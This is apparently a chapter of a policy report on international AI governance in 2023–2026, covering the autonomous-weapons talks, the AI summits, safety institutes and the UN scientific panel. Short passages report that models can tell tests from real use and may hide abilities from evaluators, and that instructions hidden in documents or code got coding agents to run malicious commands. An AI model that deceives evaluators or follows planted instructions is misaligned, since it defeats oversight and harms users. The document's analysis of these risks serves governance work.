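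The expert group finished on 4 September 2026. That day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that most countries present supported the draft, but that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The United States had also formally approached at least six governments to win support for its position. The group adopted a report by consensus, but Human Rights Watch called it "significantly watered down" in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

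The agreed elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without operator intervention. States should keep such weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily.

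By September 2026 the governments had provisionally settled the dispute over definitions that Chesterman blames for much of the delay, but the talks still stalled. The dispute had probably obscured a more basic disagreement about whether to have new rules.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, had told the group in August that the draft elements fulfilled the group's mandate. But ICRC (2026) added that any binding instrument would need several critical elements that the draft lacked. These included bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour the user cannot predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support, according to a later ICRC paper cited by 日本時事新聞, but the experts left it out of the final text.

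### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Governments hold a review conference of the CCW every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. On 29 October, a General Assembly committee had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The Assembly can pass a resolution by majority but cannot instruct the CCW.

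日本時事新聞 describes three plans from the conference papers. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol by the 2027 meeting, with 25 days of talks that year. A second proposal allowed until 2028, with 15 days of talks a year. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and 10 days of talks a year.

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The drafting then moved behind closed doors. The fullest account is Magnus Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of the account relies on what delegates said quietly in the corridors. However, the adopted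 text is public and matches the last stage of the account.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
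| Friday night | A plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states presume will be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Most of the concessions came from the majority, which was trying to keep Russia and the United States in the agreement. By two o'clock the text no longer committed anyone to a treaty. According to Løvold, Russia still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Both terms were then removed from the text.

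Under the final decision, the experts will write an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meet for ten days a year in 2027 and 2028, and report to the parties' 2028 meeting. Their report is to include a recommendation on whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The experts must agree on the recommendation by consensus, and the parties must then also reach consensus to adopt a protocol. The next session starts on 1 March 2027. Each year's meetings will cost an estimated 348,700 dollars, and the parties agreed to add one full-time post to the convention's small support unit.

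The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised the result but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty (Associated Press report on KSL, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

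The step looks small compared with what governments already had. The September elements contain much of what a non-binding document would need, so two more years of drafting will add most if the result is a protocol, but the conference postponed deciding whether it should be. A review clause guarantees a meeting every five years, but at the 2026 meeting the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working.

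### The case for a treaty and the case against

The American delegation argued in its November paper that a non-binding document would work better because states could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. The delegation added that autonomous functions, if used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. An older American argument, found in Breaking Defense (2023), is that a treaty would constrain the countries that obey it and hold back uses that might save lives, while doing nothing about faulty algorithms outside autonomous weapons.

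Russia argues that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, Jurist reports. India and Turkey have also favoured guidelines, according to Le Poidevin. Campaigners attribute the resistance to the leading developers' desire to avoid restrictions.

The majority replies that the laws of war were not written with machines that choose targets in mind. Every state in the talks agrees that those laws apply. A commander must, for example, distinguish civilians from combatants, but the existing treaties do not specify how long a weapon may search for targets unattended, or whether anyone may use one whose behaviour is unpredictable. The seven states that wanted a quick protocol added that negotiators should settle the remaining differences in the negotiation itself, because another round of discussion would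 only repeat the last one. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged states to agree on binding rules "before it is too late" (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

The American point about revision is the most relevant one for adaptive institutions, and the evidence for it is mixed. NIH revised its *Guidelines* fairly quickly, but it could decide alone. The cyber norms are a closer comparison because they are non-binding and many governments have to agree on any change. States have not changed the list in ten years. Making a text voluntary removes the wait for ratification, but if the text needs consensus, any state can still block revisions. The American timetable was also the slowest of the three, with a first version due at least a year after the other plans would have produced a draft protocol.

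The two processes also show how readily governments change their principles from one issue to the other. On cyber security, Russia wants a treaty, while the United States considers existing law sufficient. On autonomous weapons, Russia argues that existing law is sufficient. A realist would expect this, because each position protects what the government thinks it does well or guards against what it fears most.

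### The arithmetic of consensus

Suppose that each of *n* states independently accepts a text with probability *p*. The chance that all of them accept it is *pⁿ*. For the 128 parties to the CCW and a probability of 0.99, this is 0.99¹²⁸, or about 0.28, so a text that each state is almost certain to accept would still fail nearly three times out of four.

| States that must agree | Chance if each is 99% likely to accept | Chance if each is 99.9% likely |
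|---|---|---|
| 15 (first cyber expert group) | 86% | 99% |
| 25 (the 2017 cyber group) | 78% | 98% |
| 128 (CCW) | 28% | 88% |
| 193 (all UN members) | 14% | 82% |

Under a consensus rule, each of 128 states would have to be about 99.5% likely to accept a text for it to have an even chance of adoption. Under a two-thirds rule, the text would pass more than 99.9% of the time even if each state were only 80% likely to accept it. Revision widens this gap because every change needs a new consensus. If the chance of reaching consensus is 28% each time, the chance of agreeing on a first text and then on two revisions is about 2%.

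The historical results do not match the table. The cyber group of 15 failed to reach consensus in 2005, while the whole UN membership reached it in 2021 and again in 2025. This is mainly because states do not decide independently. They follow allies and regional groups, and most small states would rather not be the only objector. If the 128 parties voted as ten solid blocs, each 99% likely to accept, the chance of agreement would rise to about 90%. In principle, the links between states could put the figure anywhere from zero, if some state always had a reason to object, to 99%, if all states moved together.

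States also differ in how likely they are to accept a text. In November 2026 nearly a hundred governments supported a binding text or were open to one, by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the outcome depended on a few that did not. An average probability of acceptance hides these differences. If 126 states are certain to accept and the other two are each 30% likely to, the chance that all accept is 9%. Counting open opponents can also mislead, because a government that dislikes a text can stay quiet while Russia blocks it.

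The calculation also assumes a fixed text, whereas negotiators rewrite the text until nobody objects. Consensus forums therefore reach agreement more often than the formula suggests, but on weaker texts. In Geneva, for example, the parties reached consensus after spending about twelve hours removing the language that blocked it from the drafts.

### Why governments still defend consensus

The best argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps the countries with the weapons in the talks. The CCW's 128 parties include all the major military powers, which some other weapons treaties lack. Japan told the UN in 2024 that rules need consensus to be effective in a severe security environment, and that every state with the advanced technology should take part. If Japan joined a protocol without Russia, China, North Korea and the United States, it would accept limits that its neighbours and its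 main ally did not.

This argument is strongest when the major powers in a forum are at least willing to bargain. The leading nuclear states can also count on seats on the IAEA's Board, but they have no veto there, whereas any party to the CCW can block any decision, including the adoption of an agenda. Because each CCW protocol binds only the states that ratify it, the United States and Russia could have let the others negotiate one and then declined to join. They resisted even that, probably because a widely accepted treaty can stigmatize a weapon and make allies reluctant to host or share it.

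### Treaties made by leaving a blocked forum

Governments have bypassed the CCW's procedures twice before, first over anti-personnel landmines. In 1996 a review conference agreed only on tighter restrictions, although many states wanted a ban. That October Canada invited willing governments to Ottawa, where its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. They finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it in December, 14 months after the Ottawa meeting.

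Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the 2006 review conference failed to agree on negotiations. States adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. The treaty had 112 parties in 2026, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). The CCW's members kept trying to write a weaker protocol of their own until they gave up in 2011.

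The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. For a time, the landmine ban still changed how non-members behaved. Legal trade in the mines almost stopped, and the United States hardly used them for decades. But Russia has laid mines on a vast scale in Ukraine, and in 2023 and 2024 the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions and then landmines. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which is not bound by it. They withdrew over the same kind of unequal limits that worry Japan.

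A blocked group can also go to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have more than 154 votes, and Løvold thinks they must now pursue the treaty outside the CCW.

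Leaving would let them move faster and choose a voting rule for later changes. Parties to the landmine treaty can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority, though it binds only those that accept it, and they have never used this power. The weapon itself is a harder problem. An inspector can recognise a landmine, and an army that gives it up loses a cheap and rather old-fashioned device. An autonomous drone may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software, so parties would find it difficult to check one another, let alone the countries that stayed out.

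## The AI summits and what they left behind

AI summits have no members and no voting rule. The host government chooses the guests and the theme, drafts a declaration and collects signatures. A government that objects can refuse to sign, but unlike Russia in the weapons talks, it cannot stop the others from signing. Governments held four of these summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and Switzerland plans to host the next in 2027.

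### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and all 28 countries present, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which states that frontier AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again in 2024, but accepted no specific obligations.

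On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group, without China, met AI company executives to discuss testing. Four leading developers agreed there to let governments test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The article cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's new testing institute that access by late April 2024. The official record, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), may explain why. In it, governments describe their plans and developers acknowledge a responsibility to test, but no company commits to giving governments access to a model.

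Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit, partly online, in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusivity to the theme of safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds for "severe risk", the level at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. One such risk was a model finding ways to evade human oversight. China attended the ministers' session but did not join their statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). The ministers were supposed to settle the thresholds at the next summit, in France.

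France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of private investment, and a speaker at the opening told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that companies presented their safety frameworks in hotels away from the venue. Chesterman notes that many attendees thought the summit resembled a trade show.

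The Paris statement called for open, inclusive and ethical AI. Fifty-eight countries signed it, including China and India, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that the British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided national security, while Vice President JD Vance warned against over-regulation.

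India renamed the event again, as the AI Impact Summit, and made access to the technology its main concern. The guest list was the widest so far. When the New Delhi Declaration came out in February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations supported it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91 countries and organisations. The United States, China and Britain all endorsed it. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary projects such as pooling research capacity. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as "big on investment". Some AI companies promised in New Delhi to publish data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. These promises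 are useful, but much easier to keep than the ones companies had made in Seoul.

### The International AI Safety Report

A British minister told the UK Parliament that the governments at Bletchley had commissioned a "State of the Science" report from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern machine learning. It became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, a full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

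About thirty governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominate an expert to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Bengio and the independent researchers who write the report decide its content. At the UN's climate panel, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, so a single delegation can hold out for a weaker sentence. Bengio's writers avoid that bargaining, but a government that never approved the text can easily ignore it. The British institute also supplies the secretariat, so the report depends heavily on one country's goodwill.

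The writers soon decided that a yearly report was too slow. In October and November 2025 they issued two short "key updates", a much faster pace than that of the ozone panels. The first covered what new models could do. The second covered safeguards and found that skilled attackers who had ten tries could get past those of leading models about half the time.

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, which narrowed its subject to risks that arise at the frontier of AI. It found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, so reassuring test results were weaker evidence of how a model would behave after release. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. *Time* reported at the edition's release that the United States did not back it, although it had supported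 the previous one.

The report works well as a way of keeping evidence current, but it has had less effect on the summits it was written for. The first full edition came out less than two weeks before the Paris meeting, where the organisers gave it a session in a back room, according to RUSI. Ali Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, points out in his slides, *Paris AI Summit summary*, that the Paris declaration does not mention the report. Unlike the parties to the Montreal Protocol, governments at the summits have never been required to review their decisions in light of expert reports. The UN has since appointed its own scientific panel.

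### The network of safety institutes

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley to test frontier models and study their risks. The United States, Japan and Singapore soon set up their own. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to encourage networks among these bodies. An international network of them first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Kenya among its ten founding members.

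Its main joint work has been a series of exercises in which teams from different countries run the same tests and compare results.

| Exercise | What the teams did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, on answering from a supplied text without inventing facts, and in several languages | Small differences in how each team set up a test could change the scores |
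| Published June 2025 | Put more than 6,000 translated prompts to a Mistral model and a Google model in ten languages, covering harms such as crime and breaches of privacy | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check the AI system that graded the answers |
| July 2025 | Tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, for leaks of private data, fraud and hacking ability | Testers needed to read the record of each step an agent took, because the final result could hide unsafe behaviour |

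The teams moved from testing question answering to testing agents within eight months, roughly as the industry did. This is the clearest case of adaptation in the series, though the results are modest. Anyone could already download the models used in the first two exercises, so the tests could not affect whether a company released them. Regulators must accept results from the OECD's test methods for nanomaterials but not from the institutes' tests, so a developer has little to gain by passing one or to lose by refusing it.

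The institutes' names changed with their governments' priorities. Days after the Paris summit, Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would focus on crime and national security, not bias or free speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and added the task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation. At the end of that year, the institutes' network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

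The institutes' work changed less than their new names suggest. In May 2026 the American centre announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). But an institute that exists by executive decision can also lose its role by one. In June President Trump issued an order creating a separate voluntary scheme, under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gave the centre's parent agency only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues consider it unclear whether the scheme will use the centre's evaluations.

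### The promises companies made in Seoul

On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Zhipu took part even though China's government did not join the ministers' statement the next day. The British government kept the list open until at least February 2025, by which time it had 20 companies.

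Each company promised to do the following:

1. Assess the severe risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, taking account of governments' views.
3. Explain how it would keep a model below the thresholds, and not develop or release the model at all if it could not.
4. Publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit, and report publicly on how it was carrying the framework out.

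METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. All 12 were signatories, so the compliance rate was 60% (12 of 20). Mistral AI and Zhipu were among the eight signatories missing from METR's count.

Publishing a document is the easiest of the promises to keep. In late 2025 the French group SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI calculated that a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score only 52%. The percentages depend on SaferAI's choice of criteria, and a young industry would probably do badly against standards from older ones. But that is a weaker explanation for the 52%, which means that on many criteria no company did well.

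Neither review could establish whether companies followed their own frameworks, which would require access to their records. The Seoul commitments were also loosely worded, with no date by which a company must publish its test results. Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 and published a first, brief account of its safety tests about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was honouring them.

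Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance, arguing that pausing alone would do little good while rivals continued. Both companies adapted quickly, but they were responding to competition. The Seoul text has no procedure for a government or anyone else to object.

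Legislation has given the promises some force. Since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must also write one. Legislators in both places could start from documents that companies had already produced. They seem unlikely to have settled on this duty so soon without the Seoul summit, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published early versions of their frameworks before it or around the same time.

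### The Hiroshima code

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, began a parallel effort under Japan's presidency in 2023. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, it published a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release and reporting incidents. The code included no way to check whether developers followed it, so the G7 asked the OECD to design one.

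The OECD piloted a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 2024 and opened the final version in February 2025. Participants describe how they identify and manage risks, protect their systems and label AI-generated content, among other things. The OECD publishes the answers without checking whether they are true. Twenty organisations had reported by the time the OECD analysed the first round in September 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, many Japanese companies and a preparatory school in South Korea, but not Meta or xAI.

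The mixture suggests that the framework is better at attracting organisations that want to show good intentions than at covering the riskiest developers. Unlike the summits, though, the process has a permanent organisation whose staff collect the reports and can revise the questions. The G7 updated the framework in May 2026. Its leaders met at Évian the following month, with the heads of several AI companies at lunch, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts did not mention the process. The OECD can probably keep collecting reports without the leaders' attention, but it cannot make companies take part.

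### The Paris Call of November 2026

Interest in frontier risks revived in 2026. Chesterman sees signs that governments grew more willing to act after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that raised particular concern about cyber security. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway issued an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries backed it on the day it appeared, according to the Office of the President of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026).

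On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Macron, who had presided over the trade show, now spoke of "real risks to our collective security" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration is open to new endorsements, according to the Canadian page, which would explain the extra governments.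 The text also varies, as the French and Dutch versions name verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian one, which may be an earlier draft, does not.

The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories agreed to create a common framework for evaluation and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository.

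Some of this goes beyond Seoul, especially the attention to models that companies use internally before any release. But the declaration does not assign the repository to any organisation, set a date for the common framework or schedule a meeting to review progress. On serious incidents, the signatories agreed only to strengthen existing reporting and explore whether a new mechanism would help. Stanciuc reports that the text contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak. In Seoul two and a half years earlier, governments had promised to work on such limits.

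Who did not sign matters as much as the text. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, although Google and Meta had both accepted the Seoul commitments. The signatories include two of the leading American developers but not the US or Chinese governments, which have authority over most of the world's frontier companies.

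### Evidence or politics

Between 2023 and early 2026, the summits' attention to severe risks declined even as the reports on those risks grew more detailed, which suggests that evidence did not set the agenda. The sharpest turn came in February 2025, weeks after a new American president took office and days after the first full safety report was published. The United States refused to endorse the Paris statement that month, but a year later it endorsed the New Delhi statement, which asked nothing specific of it. This pattern fits the realist view that states act on their own interests.

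The events of late 2026 fit that account less well. Macron was president of France at both Paris meetings, so a change of government cannot explain his change of emphasis, which followed new models whose abilities worried security officials. Other motives are possible, including a wish to lead where Washington would not. Evidence from a working product seems to have moved some governments that a careful report had not. The two governments that matter most still did not sign the text.

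Supporters of informal summits can fairly reply that a formal process would have produced nothing by now. Bengio's team delivered its interim report six months after Bletchley. The institutes met and published a first joint test six months after Seoul, and twelve companies had frameworks within ten months of promising them. All of this happened without parliamentary ratification. By comparison, the IAEA and the Kigali Amendment took years to negotiate. Informality also limited the damage when governments disagreed, since 58 countries could sign in Paris without the United States, whereas a Russian objection in Geneva held up everyone.

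That defence is more persuasive about starting projects than about sustaining them, because a host who can set a new agenda in a few months can drop the old one just as fast. The severe-risk thresholds disappeared without any government having to vote against them or give a reason. The projects that lasted had been taken up by a national institute or the OECD, or written into statute. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to advance international AI standards, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). The two governments missing from the Paris Call, the United States and China, both belong to the G20 and could join an agreement there if they were willing to sign one.

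## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The AI summits depend on whichever government hosts the next one. The United Nations has set up two bodies that depend less on any single country. One is a scientific panel whose members serve fixed terms, and the other is a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance that all 193 member states can attend. Both were kept from a longer list of proposals, and neither can make rules. Governments have planned one formal opportunity to decide their future, probably in late 2027.

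### From seven proposals to two bodies

In October 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. On 19 September 2024 they published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which made seven recommendations. Three days later governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that took up some of these recommendations. Diplomats had settled nearly all of the Compact before the final report came out, so they must have worked mostly from the Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023.

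| What the Advisory Body recommended | What became of it |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel, with a yearly report, quarterly digests and special reports on emerging risks | Created in 2025, with one report a year and briefs when the panel sees a need |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | Created in 2025, but only once a year |
| An exchange for technical standards | The Compact only called on standards bodies to work together |
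| A network of training centres for poorer countries | The Compact promised partnerships but created no network |
| A global fund for AI | Still in preparation in July 2026 |
| A global framework for AI training data | The Compact created a working group on data governance in general |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | The UN instead turned its technology envoy's office into one for all digital technology |

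The list did not include an international AI agency, which was the most ambitious idea, so governments never had to refuse it. The Advisory Body had considered an agency and decided against recommending one for the time being, though it thought governments might need a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious.

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on the panel and the Dialogue. They began consulting governments on 17 January 2025, according to the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The third draft, in June, explicitly limited the text to non-military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote on 26 August 2025, as resolution 79/325.

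Excluding military AI probably made agreement easier, but it also bars the panel from studying autonomous weapons. The governments negotiating over those weapons have no scientific panel of their own.

### What the resolution permits

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets out the rules for both bodies. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends 40 of them, and the Assembly appoints the panel for three years. The list must balance regions and sexes. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest and continue to do so once appointed, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures.

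The panel writes one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", wording close to that used by the UN's climate panel. It may tell governments, for example, that tests for dangerous abilities are unreliable, but it may not tell them to license developers. Its members serve in a personal capacity and control their own text. Governments can question the co-chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year but, unlike at the climate panel, they do not approve the text.

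The Dialogue lasts up to two days and takes place alongside other UN meetings, alternating between Geneva and New York. The president of the UN General Assembly appoints two ambassadors as co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary at the end. The panel and the Dialogue both have to rely on the UN's existing resources and any donations.

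At the Geneva press briefing, an AFP reporter asked whether the first Dialogue would produce a joint statement. Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of the co-chairs, pointed to the co-chairs' summary instead, according to the transcript in the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. A summary is the practical choice because diplomats could hardly negotiate a text among 193 states in two days. No government can block the summary, since it belongs to the two co-chairs who wrote it, but this also means that no government has agreed to anything in it.

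The drafters postponed the negotiation without ruling it out. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will inform a review of the Compact.

### The vote on the members

The Assembly normally makes appointments of this kind without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for one. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Under the consensus rule of the weapons talks, the American objection alone would have stopped the panel.

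The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN (2026) record of the meeting. In this view, the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. AP (2026) reported that the United States also would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it considered the choice of panel members "non-transparent". Eight days later, Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

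These two bodies have no authority, so the point about authority makes more sense as a worry about where they might lead. That worry has some basis, since Uruguay, speaking for the main group of developing countries and China, told the same meeting that the group had long called for "comprehensive international frameworks".

The complaint about how the panel's members were selected deserves a fuller answer than it got. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The resolution also required him to publish his criteria. But the Assembly voted on all 40 names together. Ukraine abstained because it objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain urged the new members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish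 those procedures.

The panel includes two Chinese scientists and, despite their government's vote, two Americans. By June 2026 Washington was open to some cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a State Department official still opposed global standards but saw a use for working together on harms people actually experience.

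### What the panel reported

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. It will issue its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to a UN (2026) press release. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it they may be too late. Collingridge described the same problem, but the panel also explained why the evidence on AI arrives late. Developers design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Models may have memorised the answers to published tests. Some can recognise when they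 are being tested, and could hold back abilities that would worry the testers.

AI systems' abilities keep growing. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. One study found that the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. The panel described some of its figures on AI research tasks as lower bounds, because models had improved since the researchers published them.

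Control of AI is highly concentrated. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of these models. The United States also had three quarters of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Meanwhile, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, took no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Even many rich governments lack staff who can assess a frontier model.

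Several of the panel's findings concern people who rarely feature in debates on frontier risk. Translation software has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" in Tigrinya, a language that seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel took the difference as a sign that national institutions shape the outcome, but said the research did not yet support a clear conclusion about jobs. It was also uncertain about AI's effect on economy-wide productivity and about how much AI helps someone who wants to cause a pandemic.

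The section on AI agents contains the strongest warnings. Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Adding a human reviewer at the end of a process does not automatically make the process safer.

Much of the panel's material on testing and control overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites repeatedly. The two projects share a leader and some sources, so their agreement should not count as two separate confirmations. The panel covers a broader range of subjects and, more usefully, has a broader membership. A government that regards the safety report as a British project would find it harder to say that about a text by experts from 37 countries.

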